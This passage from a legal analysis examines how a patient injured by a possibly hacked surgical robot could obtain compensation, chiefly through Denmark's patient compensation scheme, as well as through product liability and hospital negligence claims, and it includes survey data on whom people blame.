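The patient in the example case has better evidence of causation than Mracek had, because the artery tore when the instrument moved, not after a long interruption. But the fault code is no better evidence than Mracek's error messages. A court that followed his case would expect evidence against surgical error, poor maintenance and faults in other equipment, so the patient should hire an expert to examine the robot and its data, which Mracek did not do.

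The manufacturer could also argue that the attack was another reasonable cause, which would defeat the malfunction theory. Under Beglinger's proposal, the manufacturer would have to support that argument with evidence, which would give the patient much of the proof needed for a design claim based on the open channel. Under the present rule, it might only have to mention that an attack was possible, and it could then answer the design claim by denying that anyone had proved one.

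A judge should not let the manufacturer benefit from both positions without evidence for either. The patient can reduce the risk by pleading the two claims as alternatives and using American discovery to obtain the console log, the robot log and the April reports. If the logs contain only the fault code and the hospital has no useful network records, the patient may have only the surgeon's testimony and an expert's inspection, and whether that evidence reaches a jury will depend heavily on the state.

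## Can the patient be compensated without suing the manufacturer?

A patient injured by a surgical robot in Denmark can apply to a compensation scheme funded by hospital owners and their insurers. The patient does not have to show that anyone was careless or that the robot was legally defective, and can succeed where a claim against the manufacturer would fail. In countries without such a scheme, the main alternative to suing the manufacturer is to sue the hospital or the surgeon, usually for negligence.

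### How the Danish scheme works

The rules are in the Danish act on complaints and compensation in health care. Retsinformation (2024), the official legal database, publishes the version consolidated in August 2024, but a later notice there cites a consolidation from October 2025, so a patient's lawyer should check for amendments. Patienterstatningen, the Patient Compensation Association, decides the claims. Insurers and self-insured public authorities set it up, but it works like a public authority.

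The patient starts by applying for compensation, which is free and does not require a lawyer, according to Patienterstatningen's 2025 leaflet *Har du fået det værre af behandling eller medicin*. The patient must apply within three years of when they knew or should have known of the injury, and within ten years of the injury. Health professionals who learn of an injury that may qualify, such as a surgeon who saw an instrument move by itself and hurt the patient, must tell the patient and help with the application.

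The Association then gathers the evidence. It can demand hospital records, police reports and other information free of charge and within 30 days, and it can have witnesses examined in a district court. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja add that the patient may see the material and submit more, but does not have to.

Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja also believe that the Association can require the manufacturer to explain a robot's logs, but this is less certain. The act's rule on drug injuries names the pharmaceutical company among those who must supply information, while the rule on treatment injuries names hospitals and doctors but no device manufacturer. The treatment rule does cover "others concerned", which may include the manufacturer.

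If the Association accepts the claim, the region that runs the public hospital normally pays. A private hospital pays through its insurance if the patient or a health insurer bought the treatment. Under the act, payment is due only after the one-month period for appeals, although Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja write that a patient who accepts the decision receives the money on the day of the decision. Nobody can reclaim the money after it is paid unless the patient knowingly gave false information or withheld something decisive.

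Appeals go first to a board chaired by a judge, with medical experts and members chosen by regions, insurers, lawyers and patients' organisations. Either side can take the board's decision to court within six months. An appeal to the board suspends payment, even if the region files it. In a 2018 committee report from the Danish parliament, one party worried that regions could delay payment just by appealing, and suggested paying patients perhaps 10 per cent in the meantime.

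### Why the Association need not identify an attack

Section 20 of the act covers injuries caused by errors or failures in technical apparatus, instruments or other equipment used in treatment, regardless of why the equipment failed. If an instrument jumps and tears an artery, the Association can accept the claim without deciding whether a worn cable, a programming mistake or an intruder caused the jump.

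The equipment failure must "most likely" have caused the injury, which roughly means more probably than not. In U.2011.1019H, which Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja cite, relatives blamed a bladder catheter for a woman's death. The Danish Supreme Court dismissed the claim because she already had so many diseases that the catheter was unlikely to have caused her death. An artery that tears as the instrument moves is much easier to connect to the equipment.

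To the surgeon, a robot that moves without the surgeon's command has plainly failed, so a region would have a weak argument if it claimed that the robot did not fail because it accurately carried out a false command. The argument is also weak because the section covers "errors", which could include a missing check on commands. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja point out that if the attacker has hidden all traces, the surgeon can still testify that the machine failed, and the case continues as an ordinary equipment failure.

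The act also allows compensation if an experienced specialist would have acted differently and avoided the injury, or if a complication was worse than a patient should reasonably have to tolerate. These grounds could help if the Association concluded that the surgeon had moved the instrument after all, although neither guarantees payment.

Equipment failures are a very small part of the Association's work. Patienterstatningen's *Behandlingsskader Landstal 2025* (2026) records 16,621 new claims for treatment injuries in 2025 and 13,913 decisions on whether patients were entitled to compensation. The Association accepted 25 per cent of the claims it decided, but only 18 claims under the equipment rule. The figures do not show how many equipment claims it rejected, so they are a poor guide to the chances of compensation for a patient injured by a robot. They suggest, however, that its staff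 have few opportunities to learn to read a robot's logs.

### How much the patient receives

The scheme calculates compensation by the same rules as the Danish courts. It covers lost earnings, reduced earning capacity, permanent injury, pain and suffering, and medical expenses. The Association then subtracts a fixed sum, which was DKK 8,930 (about €1,200) in 2025.

A ministry draft of November 2025 would replace this deduction with a percentage of the compensation, capped at DKK 14,000, according to Danske Regioner's *Svar på høring over udkast til lov om ændring af lov* (2025). The regions supported the draft. Under it, a patient with a serious injury would lose more than now, but still less than €2,000.

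Compensation for a treatment injury has no general ceiling, but the act limits awards for drug injuries to DKK 5 million per person and DKK 100 million for a series of injuries with the same cause. For other injuries, the textbook extract *Uddrag Personskadeserstatning* mentions only a maximum for lost earning capacity, which comes from the general act on damages and so also applies in court.

### Can the region recover the money from the manufacturer?

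Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja write that the scheme "completely excludes the manufacturer and costs them nothing", though they could not establish whether manufacturers contribute to it. They also note that the Association does not publicly pursue manufacturers. The act does not list manufacturers among those who must pay compensation, but this does not make them immune.

Section 26 prevents patients from claiming against anyone else for a loss that the scheme covers. Section 27 allows the payer to recover from a health care provider only if the injury was caused intentionally or through gross negligence. Section 28 exempts liability under the Product Liability Act from both restrictions. The patient can therefore still sue the manufacturer under that act, but cannot be paid twice for the same loss.

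The region can probably recover its payment too. The act restricts recovery from health care providers but not from manufacturers, so the better reading is that it leaves the matter to general Danish law. The 2024 Directive also accepts claims by someone who has taken over the injured person's right. A manufacturer could still argue that parliament intended no such recovery for devices, because the act gives the state the patient's product liability claim after a drug injury but does not expressly transfer the patient's claim to the region.

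Section 26 appears to block a fault-based claim against the manufacturer under Danish law, because section 28 makes an exception only for the Product Liability Act. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja present the fault claim as a separate option and do not discuss this obstacle. So if a robot was secure when the manufacturer sold it in 2024 but became insecure later, the scheme may be the patient's only realistic source of compensation.

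### When a hospital is liable without fault

In two judgments, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained how the 1985 Directive affects hospitals. In *Veedfald* (C-203/99), decided in 2001, a Danish hospital had flushed a donated kidney with a fluid made in the dispensary of another hospital under the same public owner. The fluid was defective and the kidney became unusable. The Court rejected the owner's arguments that the fluid had never been put into circulation and that a tax-funded hospital had no economic purpose in making it.

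A public hospital that makes its own medical product can be liable as the manufacturer. This could matter if a hospital's engineers write software that sends commands to a robot, but it does not help a patient whose hospital only bought the robot.

In *Dutrueux* (C-495/10, decided in 2011), a heated mattress with a defective temperature control had burned a 13-year-old boy during an operation in Besançon. French law made the public hospital liable for defective equipment even if it was not at fault. The EU Court of Justice held that the Product Liability Directive does not regulate the liability of a hospital that only uses a product, so France could keep its rule as long as the patient or the hospital could still hold the manufacturer liable.

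A French public hospital could presumably be liable in the same way for a robot that carried out an intruder's commands, if a court found the robot defective. The Danish scheme also fits the judgment well, because section 28 keeps the claim against the manufacturer open. If the scheme excluded the manufacturer, as Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja say it does, it would be much harder to reconcile with the judgment.

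### Negligence by the hospital or the surgeon

If neither a scheme nor strict liability applies, the patient has to sue the hospital or the surgeon for negligence. In Denmark, section 26 largely rules out such a claim because the scheme replaces it.

A hospital may be careless if it connects a surgical robot to the same network as its office computers, contrary to the manufacturer's instructions. The patient must also show that a separate network would have kept the intruder out, which could be difficult if nobody knows how the intruder got in. A missed update is easier to connect to the injury if installing it would have fixed the weakness the intruder used.

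A hospital that takes a few weeks to test an urgent update should consider disconnecting the robot in the meantime. The hospital would have the weakest legal position if it knew an intruder was on its network and went ahead with a planned robotic operation that could safely have waited. This argument does not depend on the robot's design, so it would be equally useful in an American negligence suit.

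The surgeon cannot inspect the robot's command channel, and so should not normally be liable for its weakness. A claim against the surgeon would usually allege that they failed to stop. If the first false movement tore the artery, stopping afterwards would not have prevented the injury. If the instrument had already jumped twice without doing harm, the surgeon would need a good reason for continuing. There may be one, since stopping the robot mid-operation and finishing by hand also carries risks.

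### Whom people blame

Surgeons may get more blame than they deserve. In *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues (2022) asked 2,191 people in 78 countries whether the surgeon, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or another party was most responsible for an injury in each of five hypothetical operations.

| What happened | Most often blamed | Share of respondents |
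|---|---|---|
| A major blood vessel was cut during a remotely controlled operation | The remote surgeon | 67.6% |
| A robotic telescope malfunctioned and misled the surgeon | Manufacturer | 69.6% |
| A correctly programmed robot misplaced a screw in the spine | Manufacturer | 63.4% |
| A robot replaced a hip as planned, but the patient's pain got worse | Surgeon | 45.6% |
| A fully autonomous robot could not manage a complication | Manufacturer | 36.7% |

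In the last case, the surgeon had only referred the patient to the robot, yet 33.4 per cent considered the surgeon most responsible, and another 23.3 per cent chose the hospital.

None of the cases involved an attack. In the first, a remote operation, the respondents heard of no technical fault, and two thirds blamed the surgeon. In the second, they knew that the equipment had malfunctioned, and more than two thirds blamed the manufacturer. An undetected attack would look like the first case, so a surgeon has a strong personal interest in preserving the robot's logs.

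The survey shows respondents' opinions about who is responsible, which do not determine legal liability. Jamjoom and colleagues recruited people through social networks and an online platform that paid a dollar per response, so the sample does not represent the public of any country. Respondents also had to choose one main culprit, whereas a court can hold several parties liable. Of the 811 answers that chose another party, 308 included a comment that nobody was responsible. A compensation scheme fits that view because it can pay the patient without blaming anyone.

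### Should other countries copy the scheme?

Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja recommend the Danish scheme as a model for other countries. The case for it is strong for patients, who avoid court fees and do not need to understand the robot, and the Association investigates at its own expense. It should usually also be faster than a lawsuit, although the 30-day deadline applies to those who supply information, not to the decision.

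The main objection is that the scheme puts little pressure on manufacturers to secure their robots, because they pay no compensation if the regions never try to recover the money. As buyers, though, regions can demand better security in their contracts. The scheme also puts less pressure on hospitals than it used to. Regions with above-average compensation payments had to inform the patient safety authority until Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om klage- og erstatningsadgang* (2024) abolished that duty.

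Because nobody has to identify the attack, the Association could compensate the patient for an equipment failure and close the case while every other robot of that model still had the same weakness. A country that copied the scheme should require its compensation body to report unexplained robot movements to the medical device regulator, and expect the payer to pursue the manufacturer when the evidence is good enough.

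Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja themselves doubt that the cover would last if attacks became common. Parliament might change the act, or the Association might stop treating attacks as equipment failures. Under the current act, a region could try to have attacks classed as other hospital accidents, which are compensated only if the hospital would be liable under ordinary rules. Parliament could also apply the ceilings for drug injuries to attacks.

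The cost would depend on the scale of the attack. The Association awarded about DKK 899 million for treatment injuries in 2025. If an attacker injured 30 patients in Danish hospitals and each lost €200,000, compensation would total about DKK 45 million, or 5 per cent of the 2025 total. For 300 patients, it would be about half of the 2025 total. The regions could easily pay the smaller sum, but the larger one would probably lead to political pressure for a limit.

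Copying the whole Danish scheme would mean replacing much of a country's medical negligence law. That is easier where public authorities run most hospitals than in the United States, where a legislature would first have to decide who should pay. A country could instead adopt only the rule on equipment failure, which seems affordable because Denmark accepted only 18 such claims in a year. But hospitals and patients would argue about whether the robot or the surgeon had caused the injury, a dispute the full scheme partly avoids.

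### The example case under the scheme

If the operation in the example case took place in a Danish public hospital, the patient should apply to the Association before considering a lawsuit. The fault code, the medical records and the surgeon's statement that the instrument moved without a command would probably be enough to show an equipment failure. The patient would receive the €200,000, less the deduction, after the appeal period ended.

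The region could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. It would have to prove the defect and the causal link, as the patient would have, but it would be better placed to do so because its own hospital holds the network records.

The patient's position hardly changes across the three variants. Neither the robot's date of sale nor the hospital's failure to install the May update matters under the scheme, although that failure could reduce what the region recovers. In variant C, if the manufacturer escaped liability, the patient would still be paid and the region would bear the loss.

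Outside Denmark, the patient in the main example would have a weak negligence claim against the hospital, because the manufacturer had not told the hospital about the open channel. The claim would depend on whether the hospital should have kept the robot on a separate network. It would be stronger in variant B, especially if the May notice had explained the danger and the hospital had kept using the robot without taking any precautions.
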